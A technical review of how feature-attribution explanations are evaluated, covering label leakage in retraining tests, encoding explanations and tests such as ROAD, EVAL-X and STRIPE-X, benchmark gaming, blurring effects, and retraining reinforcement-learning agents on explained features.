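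Leakage raises the retrained model's accuracy whether the test keeps the explained features or removes them, but the effect on the explanation's score is opposite. If the test keeps the features, high accuracy counts in the explanation's favour, so leakage makes the kept features look sufficient. If the test removes them, high accuracy counts against the explanation. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and removing it leaves a hole on that side. A retrained classifier can get the answer from the position of the hole, so a correct explanation gets a bad score.

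The problem is worse if the explainer has access to the correct label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a fraction of the features can then predict the label better than all the features can, because the mask hides whatever supports the other answers. For example, if a policy tosses a fair coin at a fork, nobody can predict its turn from the state more than half the time. But an explainer with access to the turn it took can highlight the corridor on that side, and a student trained on those highlights will be right every time. If a student agrees with the original policy more often than any student with the full state could, leakage is the likely reason. Madsen and colleagues report that recursive ROAR leaks the correct label in text tasks, and they think this makes its faithfulness curves oscillate.

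### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues split the result of a retraining test into three parts. Let $C$ be the label (for a policy, the action), $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the altered image that the new model trains on. Then

$$\underbrace{I(x'; C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C; x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

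The outcome limits how accurate the retrained model can be. Feature information is what the remaining pixel values reveal about the label when the mask is already known, and it is the only part the test should measure. Mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the label. The mitigator is what the mask would still reveal about the label once the altered image is known, so it is large when the mask is hard to infer from that image.

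In the maze example, with all four actions equally likely, the feature information is 0 and the mask information is 2 bits. Grey paint makes the mask visible, so the mitigator is 0 and the outcome is 2 bits. If the tester uses black paint instead, every altered image is completely black, so the mitigator rises to 2 bits, the outcome falls to 0, and the student can only guess.

To see how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks for CIFAR-10 images, without the pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. They also trained a small network to detect which pixels had been filled in. It made almost no mistakes when every removed pixel had the same fixed value, so the mitigator must have been close to zero in that case.

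A mask that traces an aeroplane is not arbitrary, because it has the shape of an aeroplane, and a network can recognise that shape. A retrained network can therefore score well on CIFAR-10 while learning very little from the pixel values that the test is supposed to assess.

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the filled-in pixels harder to spot. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each direct neighbour 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so a network can't detect exact averages.

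With the new filling, different versions of the test rank eight attribution methods much more similarly. The table shows the rank correlations between these rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Versions compared | Fixed value | ROAD filling |
|---|---|---|
| Top pixels removed first or last, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Top pixels removed first or last, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
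| With or without retraining, top pixels removed first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, top pixels removed last | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The results for the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients show the effect of leakage clearly. With a fixed filling value, it was the worst of four variants when the top-ranked pixels were removed first and the best when they were removed last. Masks that give away the label would produce this pattern. With the new filling, it was the best in both cases.

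Retraining now changes the ranking so little that ROAD skips it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Without retraining, no model trains on the explanation's masks, and the test again evaluates the original network.

Agreement between tests is weaker evidence than a check against a known answer, because the tests can share a bias. Cai and colleagues also object that many attribution methods score a pixel relative to a particular reference, such as a black image, so a test that replaces removed pixels with something else measures a different effect from the one the scores describe.

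### Explainers that learn a code

An explainer can learn a code like the corner-pixel one without anyone designing it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor predicts the label from those features alone. Training rewards correct predictions and either penalises or limits the number of features. One of these methods, L2X, learned to classify handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. The selector had classified the digit itself and passed the answer to the predictor through its choice of pixel.

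Two lemmas show that the training objective rewards this. The first assumes that the input fully determines the label and that there are at least as many features as classes. The best solution then selects at most one feature per input, because the position of one feature is enough to identify the class.

The other lemma is about features that only decide which other features matter, which Jethani and colleagues call control-flow features. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal value means heart imaging will best predict the risk of death, while a normal value means a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can pick the right scan for each patient and leave out the troponin value, because the predictor can tell from the choice of scan which rule to apply. The lemma proves that when each branch uses a different set of features,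 the best solution under the penalty omits control-flow features. In tests on three artificial datasets, the control-flow feature mattered in every case, but L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases and a similar method, INVASE, in 38% to 47%.

Retraining does not catch these codes. Jethani and colleagues point out that a model trained on the masked inputs can learn the code just as the original predictor did. Their alternative, EVAL-X, trains an evaluator on inputs from which each feature is missing at random with probability 1/2. The evaluator learns what any subset of features says about the label, but it never trains on the explainer's masks. They also built an explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor trains in the same way. On handwritten digits, the accuracies in per cent were:

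| Explainer | With its own predictor | Under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

Guessing would give about 10%, so L2X's single pixels say almost nothing about the digit once the evaluator doesn't know the code.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn these examples into a general definition. Let $x_v$ be the values of a set of features $v$, and let $E_v$ equal 1 when the explanation selects exactly that set. The explanation encodes if, for some of the selections it makes,

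$$p(y \mid x_v, E_v = 1) \neq p(y \mid x_v).$$

An explanation encodes when knowing that it chose these features gives information about the label $y$ beyond what their values give. An explanation that always selects the same features never encodes, because its choice is known in advance.

Their proof about existing tests uses three independent coin tosses, which can stand for the inputs of a delivery robot. One signal shows whether the customer is to the left or the right, another shows the same for the depot, and a flag shows whether the robot is carrying a parcel. The robot turns towards the customer 90% of the time when it has a parcel and towards the depot 90% of the time when it doesn't. An explanation that names only the signal the robot is following encodes, because the choice of signal reveals the flag's value. Anyone who relied on the explanation would conclude that the robot ignores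 whether it has a parcel.

The table compares this explanation's scores with those of two explanations that do not encode. The EVAL-X scores are average log-likelihoods, so higher is better, and guessing would score −0.69.

| Explanation | Accuracy, features removed | Accuracy, features kept | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal in use and parcel flag | 50% | 90% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Signal in use only | 50% | 90% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
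| Parcel flag only | 70% | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

ROAR gives the encoding explanation the best possible score, because the new model does no better than chance once the signal in use is removed. Puli and colleagues prove the same for FRESH, which they describe as deleting the selected inputs instead of masking them. Keeping only the selected inputs doesn't expose the encoding either. A model that receives only the value of the signal in use can turn in the direction it indicates and be right 90% of the time, without knowing which signal it is. Hiding the mask can't fix this, because the explainer has already used the flag to decide which value to pass on.

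EVAL-X gives a lower log-likelihood when the explanation omits the flag. Given only the customer signal, its evaluator assigns a 70% probability to the robot turning that way, since the signal matters only when there is a parcel. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X log-likelihood never encodes. But if an explanation may name only one feature, none can reach that score, and the encoding explanation scores higher than the one that always names the flag. Measuring EVAL-X by accuracy would not reveal the omission, because a guess made with 70% confidence is still right 90% of the time here.

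Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[I(E_v; y \mid x_v)\right].$$

The expectation is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. For a large enough $\alpha$, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. The table uses $\alpha = 20$, as Puli and colleagues did in their experiments.

They also tried the tests on images made of four patches, in which the colour of one patch determines which of two animal photographs supplies the label. An explanation that selected the right photograph but not the coloured patch tied with the best explanation under ROAR. Under EVAL-X it scored −0.41, better than the −0.61 of an explanation that always selected the same photograph. Under STRIPE-X it scored −0.87, worse than the explanation that never varied. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it produced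 this encoding explanation for every image, even though it is designed to prevent encoding.

Language models can also encode an answer in their choice of words. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge film reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by a sentence that either confirmed the adjectives or told the reader to swap them. They told the model to list every word that its judgment depended on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

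A good STRIPE-X score does not guarantee that an explanation is informative. The explanation that always names the parcel flag passes the encoding check, but the flag alone gives no information about which way the robot will turn. STRIPE-X also relies on models that estimate how the mask and the label are related, and when $\alpha$ is large, a poor estimate can give a good explanation a low score. When STRIPE-X is applied to a policy, $y$ should be the action that the original policy chose. If $y$ were the correct label, the test would be about the task rather than the policy, as Puli and colleagues note for classifiers in general.

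### Gaming the benchmarks for text

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deliberately inflated the scores of text explanations in two ways. They began with ERASER, a benchmark that runs the original model on altered texts without retraining. Its comprehensiveness score measures how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, and its sufficiency score compares the model's confidence on the highlighted words alone with its confidence on the whole text.

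Highlighted fragments don't look like normal reviews, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. Hsia and colleagues wrapped the original model in a program that detects whether its input is a full review, the highlighted words or the leftovers. The program passes full reviews to the original model, and outputs complete confidence for highlighted words and none for leftovers. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of *random* highlights from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that the best real method scored without the wrapper. Predictive performance on full reviews did not change. Freezing a model prevents it from learning a code during the test, but doesn't stop a developer from preparing the model for the test beforehand.

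Hsia and colleagues attack EVAL-X by changing the explanation, without altering the evaluator. After the original model has classified a review, they pick the words in it that are most typical of the predicted class in the training data. This explanation depends on the model's answer but on nothing else about how the model works. With ten words per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full reviews. With 100 words it was 92.4%. They counted the trick as detected if accuracy dropped by more than 10%, so EVAL-X missed it in both cases.

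This doesn't contradict the proof that the best EVAL-X explanations never encode, because the proof is about log-likelihood, and Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and a related ranking score. Accuracy also failed to separate the explanations in the robot example. A defender of EVAL-X could also say that the chosen words do predict the label, which is what EVAL-X measures. That defence works if the explanation is meant to describe the data, but a list of typical words could pass the test and still be entirely wrong about the model.

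### Blurring an explanation improves its score

Even if the mask reveals nothing about the label, its shape can still affect the result. Song and colleagues demonstrate this using the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory according to which processing a signal can't add information about its source. Let $A$ be an attribution map, $Z$ the model and explainer that produced it, and $X$ the image. If someone blurs the map without consulting the model or the data, then the blurred map $\tilde{A}$ satisfies

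$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \leq I(Z; A \mid X).$$

A test of how much an explanation reveals about the model should therefore not reward blurring as such.

Processing an explanation can still improve its score. In the coin-toss example, always selecting the first feature beat the correct explanation. Correct maps score the two features (2, 1) or (1, 2), with the higher score on the feature the model uses. Replacing these scores with their sum, 3, and a number slightly below 3 makes both maps identical, so ROAR always removes the first feature. For the model that used the second feature, this lowers accuracy after retraining from 100% with the correct map to 50%, which counts as an improvement because ROAR treats lower accuracy as better.

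Real images have a similar weakness because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. At every level of removal, removing one random rectangle from the bird photographs did more damage than removing scattered pixels, although neither kind of mask depended on a model.

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

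Blurring a map gathers its high scores into clumps, so the mask becomes more like the rectangle. Song and colleagues applied two simple filters to nine kinds of map on three image datasets, at three levels of removal. A Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each local maximum improved it in 74. ROAD did not solve the problem, since the filters improved its scores in 78 and 76 comparisons. Many of the differences were small. Grad-CAM's results under ROAR were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse.

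They also measured each mask's total variation, which is low when a mask consists of large, smooth regions. Without added blurring, total variation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

Part of the gain in ROAR scores from blurring may be real, because processing can make information easier to use even when it adds none or removes some. For example, averaging several readings from a noisy thermometer adds no information about the temperature, but it gives a better estimate than a single reading. Blurring could improve a noisy attribution map in the same way. This can't explain the results with random masks, which had no signal to clean up but whose shape still made a difference of up to 57 percentage points.

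*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* presents ROAD as a leakage-aware test and reports that its method gets the best ROAD scores on three ImageNet networks. The method's maps are also visibly smoother than those of its rivals, which could account for some of its lead.

### Which remedies hold up

ROAD's filling makes masks hard to read, which should prevent most position codes like the one in the maze. But ROAD still gives blurred maps higher scores, and hiding the mask doesn't fix the problem in the delivery robot example.

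A more general protection is to train the evaluator on masks unrelated to the explanation, as EVAL-X, F-Fidelity and the masked fine-tuning of Madsen and colleagues do. The evaluator then can't learn how an explainer encodes the answer in its choice of features. Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on deliberately degraded versions of good explainers, and it recovered the correct ranking significantly better than earlier metrics did. Gradient-based explanations look more faithful under masked fine-tuning than under Recursive ROAR, and Madsen and colleagues suspect this is partly because there is no leakage. These methods don't rule out explanations that pick typical words, and mask shape probably still has an effect, because a large hole destroys more of an image than scattered dots do. Song and colleagues expect the problem to extend to other tests that alter the input.

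STRIPE-X is the only one of these tests proven to rank every encoding explanation below every non-encoding one, but the proof doesn't cover blurring. For blurring, Song and colleagues recommend reporting the total variation of the masks alongside the scores. A random control should also match the explanation's masks in shape as well as size. One way to do this is to shuffle the masks among the images, which keeps their shapes but breaks their connection to the content.

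A newer method replaces missing features with random draws instead of a fixed value. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) uses it to train a selector and a predictor together without letting the selector signal information through the features it hides. The paper studies switch features, which matter only through which side of a threshold they fall on. Suppose a café's profit depends on hot chocolate sales below 20 °C and on iced drinks above it. If the selector replaces the temperature with 0 on every warm day, the predictor can learn that 0 means "warm", and the explanation can omit the temperature on those days without making the prediction worse. A random but realistic temperature can't signal "warm" in this way.

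Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the sign of one feature, the switch, determined which others mattered. According to their theory, a leaky method can omit the switch half the time without losing accuracy. INVASE identified it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while the median for Hide&Seek and REAL-X was 100%. In theory, the values that replace the removed features should fit those of the kept features, but drawing such values is hard, so Hide&Seek draws each feature separately. It still found the switch more than 99.4% of the time when the features were strongly correlated. On real credit-card records with artificial labels, however, roughly a third of the features it selected in the switch tasks were irrelevant.

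The same replacement would help in a rebuilding test. If the tester keeps only the signal the robot is using and redraws the other two inputs at random, a new policy can't tell which signal is genuine. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, so the tester can see that the parcel flag is missing.

Redrawing the unselected features at random doesn't stop an explainer from choosing features for the values they happen to have. Suppose a policy turns left or right for reasons unrelated to two coin-toss inputs. The explainer keeps the first toss when it matches the action and the second toss otherwise, and the tester redraws everything else. The first input then matches the action 75% of the time, since it always matches when kept and matches half the time when redrawn. A student can exploit this even though the altered states look exactly like real ones. EVAL-X would detect the problem because its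 evaluator has learned that neither toss predicts the action, and STRIPE-X would penalise it.

For a policy with a few named inputs, the simplest way to keep the choice of features from giving away the action is to use the same list of features in every state. This makes the explanation less specific. If the robot follows the customer signal on one trip and the depot signal on the next, a fixed list can't show which signal it followed on each trip. To explain both trips, the list has to include both signals and the parcel flag.

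## Retraining an agent on part of its observations

If an explanation lists the same inputs for every state, a tester can hide the other inputs and train a new agent from reward. Because the choice of inputs is the same in every state, it can't reveal the action. But an agent's actions affect what it sees next, and its rewards can depend on choices it made many steps earlier, so a correct explanation can fail a retraining test and a wrong one can pass.

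### Features for acting and features for learning

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps states to simpler ones, so that an agent treats all states with the same $\phi(s)$ alike. Keeping only the explained features is an abstraction of this kind. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman sorted abstractions into five types according to what states must have in common before they can be merged. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each type guarantees for planning, which computes a policy from a known model of the task, and for Q-learning, which learns from experience. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q$ of the return from each action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

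$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\phi(s'), a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state.

| Merged states must share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under optimal play | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal choices, though the estimates may not settle |
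| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

A correct explanation of an optimal policy guarantees only that states with the same explained features get the same action, not that they have the same value. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that merging states by their best action gives the smallest problem that still contains the optimal policy. The shortest correct explanations are therefore the most likely to cause trouble in retraining.

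Suppose an agent starts in state $s_0$, where action L leads to state $x$ and action R leads to state $y$, both without reward. In $x$ and $y$ it can choose "go" or "stop", and either choice ends the episode. Going earns 1 in $x$ and 0 in $y$, while stopping earns $-1$ in both. The optimal policy takes L, then goes, and earns 1. One explanation of its behavior is that the policy depends only on whether the agent has left $s_0$. This is correct, because the policy would also go in $y$.

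The explained features merge $x$ and $y$ into one state, $m$. A student that imitates the policy learns to take L at the start and go in $m$, so it copies the policy perfectly. Q-learning does worse. If a share $p$ of the agent's visits to $m$ are really visits to $x$, its estimate for going settles near $p$, and

$$Q(s_0, \text{L}) = \gamma \max_a Q(m, a) = \gamma p = Q(s_0, \text{R}).$$

The agent has no reason to prefer L. If it picks between L and R at random, it earns 1/2 on average. A policy that acts at random throughout earns −1/4, so the scaled performance gap is (1 − 1/2)/(1 + 1/4), or 0.4, even though the explanation is correct.

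Merging states can also make the wrong action look better. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) describes a problem with two binary variables, $X$ and $Y$. When $X = 0$, one action gives no reward and leads to a state worth 3, while the other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth at most 1. Both next states have $X = 1$. A policy that depends only on $X$ can get 3, but an agent that learns from $X$ alone can't tell the next states apart, so it takes the immediate reward of 1 and ends up with 2. Walsh and Littman's group found the same failure in a small grid world, where the horizontal position alone determined the best action, but planning with only that variable gave a suboptimal policy.

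The choice of learning algorithm therefore matters. In the example with $x$ and $y$, an algorithm that compares the returns of whole episodes can find the right policy, because L followed by "go" always earns 1 and R followed by "go" always earns 0. Walsh and colleagues say that such policy search may still work when Q-learning fails, and *Behavior Prior Representation learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point about features that preserve only the optimal action. Another option is to use the full state to estimate values during training but only the explained features to choose actions, so that the finished policy still acts on those features alone.

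Some explanations distinguish states by more than the policy's action. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states by action, then split each group on any feature that strongly affects the policy's expected return. With equal numbers of samples from $x$ and $y$, the feature that separates them has an importance score of 0.5, so a threshold below that would keep the two states apart and Q-learning would succeed. But Topin and Veloso distinguish their abstractions, which describe what a trained policy does, from those of Li, Walsh and Littman, which are for agents that still have to learn.

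### When the policy uses more than the task requires

An agent can also use a feature that the task doesn't require. In Jong and Stone's problem, both actions earn 3 in the better of the two states with $X = 1$, but after one run of Q-learning, their estimates were 3.00 and 2.60. A policy that follows these estimates takes one action in this state and the other in the worse state, so it uses $Y$. An explanation that lists only $X$ would be wrong about this policy, even though a new agent could earn the full return using $X$ alone.

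Jong and Stone wanted to know which variables the task requires, so they pooled 25 training runs to filter out accidents like this. Someone who wants to explain a single trained policy needs to keep those accidents. Jong and Stone also point out that if a relevant variable appears twice, an agent can lose either copy but not both, so removing one input at a time would make both look unnecessary.

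Policies that react to irrelevant details cause a similar problem. Li, Walsh and Littman's theory implies that features which preserve rewards and transitions also preserve the value of every action under any policy. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the policy responds to noise irrelevant to the task. For example, a car might brake in one of two road scenes that differ only in a billboard. The scenes are equivalent for the task, but the car's return from them differs. A new driver that never sees billboards could match or beat the original, and the explanation would then pass a retraining test even though it leaves out what made the original brake.

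The omitted features may have affected the original policy even if the performance gap is small. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) shows that merging states that are only roughly alike can still give nearly optimal behaviour. The original policy may constantly distinguish between those states while gaining little reward from doing so.

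### Recovering withheld features from memory

Suppose a policy balances a pole on a cart, and an explanation of the policy lists positions and angles but leaves out the cart's velocity. A tester withholds the velocity and trains a new agent that remembers its last two observations. If the cart is at 0.50 m and then at 0.53 m a fiftieth of a second later, the agent can work out that it is moving at 1.5 m/s. The agent may balance the pole perfectly, but this doesn't show that the original policy could work without velocity.

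The same can happen with variables that no sensor measures. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, study agents whose environment has a hidden property, such as the mass of a pole, which an agent can infer from the first few swings. The paper distinguishes two ways a summary of the agent's recent experience can be sufficient. The summary has observation sufficiency if it keeps all the information about the hidden property in that experience, and control sufficiency if some policy that uses the summary gets as much reward as the best policy that sees the property directly.

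Gu and colleagues suggest choosing how much experience the summary should cover by starting with a few steps and adding more until they allow an accurate prediction of the hidden property. A tester can similarly train a model to predict the withheld feature from the kept features over the last few steps. If the model succeeds, the tester hasn't really withheld the feature. If it fails, the agent might still recover what it needs, such as whether the pole is heavy or light, even though the exact mass is hard to predict.

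Giving the new agent no memory helps, but the environment can also store information. Suppose a delivery robot reads the customer signal once, at the entrance to a building, and then spends 19 more steps in the left or right corridor. A new agent that can't see the signal has to guess at the entrance. On the original's later states, it can tell from its position which way the original turned, so it can copy every remaining action. It therefore agrees with the original 97.5% of the time on those trips, even though half of its own deliveries go to the wrong customer.

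### Causal confusion

De Haan and colleagues' driver, which learned to brake when the brake light came on, is an example of causal confusion, in which a student relies on something that accompanies the original's actions without causing them. The correlation holds while the original is in control, so the student makes few errors even on new data from the original. Once the student takes over, its own actions determine what it sees, and the correlation can break. Measuring action agreement on the original's states can't detect this failure.

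De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem by also showing the student the expert's previous action in standard tasks. The tasks were MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and three Atari games, where the previous action appeared as a symbol on the screen. The students still predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out data. But when they acted for themselves, they needed far more demonstrations to do as well as students without this information, or never caught up.

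A student that sees past observations may be able to infer the previous action without being shown it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes students that infer the expert's last action this way and repeat it. If a policy keeps each action for ten steps, a student that always repeats the policy's last action agrees with it 90% of the time, whatever features the explanation lists. When that student is in control, however, it repeats its own last action and so never changes it.

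Researchers have not solved the problem in general. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms of it, including cars that stay stopped because the student has learned that stopped cars usually stay stopped. Each form has needed its own fix or a demanding method such as DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in states that the student reaches. Some researchers attribute the failures to the student visiting different states from those in its training data, rather than to causal confusion. Either way, a tester needs to let the rebuilt policy act for itself.

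In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state to decide which observations to hide from the student. They don't need to query the expert or know the rewards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an observation that influences the expert's actions. They applied it to two small control tasks, CartPole and Reacher.

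### One network for every subset of features

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible lists, so training a separate policy for each quickly becomes impractical. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to handle all of them. For each training example, they draw a random vector $G$ of zeros and ones, multiply the observation by it to hide some features, and give the network both the result and $G$:

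$$\pi_G(x) = f([x \odot G,\; G]).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each feature by its own entry in $G$. Including $G$ lets the network distinguish a hidden feature from one whose actual value is 0. Because $G$ is random, it can't leak the expert's action during training.

One way to search for the right subset is to run the policy with a different subset of features in each episode, record the returns, and fit a linear model that gives every feature a weight. As the search continues, it tries subsets with high-weight features more often, and it ends by keeping the features with positive weights. In MountainCar and Hopper, this recovered the true causes of the expert's actions and left out the misleading previous action within tens of episodes. GAIL, an imitation method that also lets the student act, took about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper.

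For the Atari games, they first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Thirty numbers have more than a billion subsets, but in two of the three games the search still matched the reward of students that weren't given the previous action. The search works best when each number describes a separate aspect of the scene. When they mixed together the three numbers that describe MountainCar, the average reward fell from −137 to −145.

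The linear model can lead the search to keep more features than necessary. Suppose two sensors give the same reading, and the policy earns 1 with at least one of them and 0 with neither. Each sensor gets a weight of 1/2, so the search keeps both, although one would be enough.

Their other search method is to ask the expert what it would do in states where the subsets' policies disagree most. This also found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper but didn't help on Atari, where they suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor guide to reward. For testing an explanation, though, agreement is still a better criterion than reward. The queries are also easy to make, because the "expert" is a trained network that can answer in any state.

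*ReCCoVER* adapts the method to agents that learn from reward. It draws a subset at random for each episode, hides the other features throughout, and updates the network by Q-learning on experience with the same subset. It then checks whether the original policy relies on misleading correlations:

1. Find critical states, which have a higher expected return than any state the agent can reach in one step.
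2. Force one feature of a critical state to a new value, which breaks its correlation with the other features. Keep the changed state only if the original policy has rarely or never visited it.
3. Run the original policy and the policies for the different subsets from that state for a few steps.
4. Flag the state if the original does much worse than the policy for some subset. If they all fail, the change may simply have made the task impossible.

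The first test used a taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The researchers added a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination, and scrambled the destination during training so that the taxi would learn to rely on the description. The method found 16 critical states, tried an average of 8.81 changes per state, and flagged four, one for each destination. In all four, the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. The method didn't flag any pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

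In the second test, a car had learned to copy the vehicle ahead and ignore the traffic light. The method found two critical states and flagged the one at the light. When the vehicle ahead ran a red light, the car followed it. The car stopped under a policy trained without access to that vehicle's action. After the researchers retrained both agents with the recommended features in the problem states, the method flagged nothing.

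The researchers had planted both faults, so they had a known answer to check against. But they tried only four of the 32 possible subsets for the taxi and three of the 64 for the car, chosen because each allowed an agent to learn at least part of the task. They also worked out by hand which states needed different features. The runs lasted three steps for the taxi and one for the car, so the policies had little time to reach different states. Because the method uses Q-learning, a policy can do badly on a subset of features that would be enough to act on but not to learn from.

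### Hiding features from a frozen policy

A tester can avoid the problem of learning from reward by averaging the original policy's own choices. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, measure how much each feature contributes to a policy's actions, to its return, and to predictions of its return. For the return, *BXRL* (2026) writes the policy with only the features in $C$ known as

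$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s').$$

This policy chooses an action by averaging what the original policy would do in all the states that share the known features, weighted by how often the original visits them. In the example with $x$ and $y$, the original takes "go" in both states, so hiding which one the agent is in doesn't change its action, and the correct explanation passes.

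*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a model given only some of the features learns the mean of its target outputs. A student trained to predict the original's action probabilities from only the features in $C$, on states the original visits, therefore approximates this average, $\pi_C$.

The local version of the measure hides features in one state and leaves the policy unchanged everywhere else, while the global version hides them in every state. The results can differ greatly. Suppose a robot passes ten forks, each with a signal that shows the safe direction, and a wrong turn ends the trip. Hiding the signal at one fork lowers its chance of success to 1/2, but hiding it at all ten lowers the chance to 1/1,024. The global version still weights states by how often the original policy visits them. A policy with less information may reach states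 that the original rarely visits, so the weights may not reflect how often it visits each state. The exact calculation also grows exponentially with the number of features, so without approximations it is practical only up to about 20 features.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, accounts exactly for how the visited states change when a feature is removed. The policy treats simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The simulation is based on about 17,000 patient records and has 716 clinical states, each described by 47 features. Gross removes a feature by setting all its weights in the network's first layer to zero. The COOL-MC software then computes every state the altered policy can reach and the exact probability that a patient survives.

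The best possible policy in this simulation gives an 87.51% chance of survival, and the trained policy achieves it. The worst possible policy still gives 63.3%. A drop to 80% after removing a feature would therefore be only about 7.5 percentage points, but 31% of the distance from the best policy to the worst.

Survival fell most when the removed feature was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross also shuffled each feature's values between states and recorded how much the policy's choices changed. Shuffling shows which features the policy depends on in the original states, while removing a feature also shows what happens after the policy's choices lead to different states. In the shuffling test, the previous dose ranked first in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding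 to the patient's condition, which could fail in patients whose condition is less closely linked to their past treatment.

COOL-MC handles only policies without memory, so the policy can't recover a removed feature from earlier observations. Yet the previous dose is a record of past treatment, as in the copycat problem. There is strong evidence that the policy depends on the dose, but how it uses the dose is less clear. The network had to learn a good treatment for each of 716 fixed sets of values, and it may use the dose partly to tell those states apart. Removing the feature is also equivalent to setting it to 0. If the network receives the dose in its original units, a 0 means that the patient got no fluid, which is different from hiding the dose.

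Gross's tests show that the previous dose is important, but not that it is enough. Testing whether it is enough would require removing the other 46 features and calculating survival again. The policy's overall return does not reveal its reliance on the previous dose, because its survival rate is already the best possible.

### Retraining on the features that an explanation selects

Few researchers have scored a policy's features, trained a new agent on only the top-ranked ones and compared it with the original. *ReShap*, a recent paper, uses Shapley values to build readable policies for two Atari games and a physics simulation and compares their performance with the original agents', but it doesn't retrain an agent on the selected features. One of the original agents took the same action throughout its recorded play of Ms. Pac-Man, so every feature scored close to zero. A new agent could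 reproduce a policy like that without observing any features.

The closest example is from robotics. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to trot, bound and recover its balance. The policies received nine types of sensor reading, 64 numbers in all. Yu and colleagues ranked them by Integrated Gradients and found that four types accounted for about 80% of the total importance: joint positions, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's linear velocity, and its angular velocity.

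Policies retrained on those four types alone performed about as well as policies with all nine and also learned two new gaits, pacing and galloping. When key readings were missing, performance or the rate of successful training dropped significantly. The retrained policies chose their own actions in the simulation, so the results reflect the states they reached, including in conditions they hadn't met in training.

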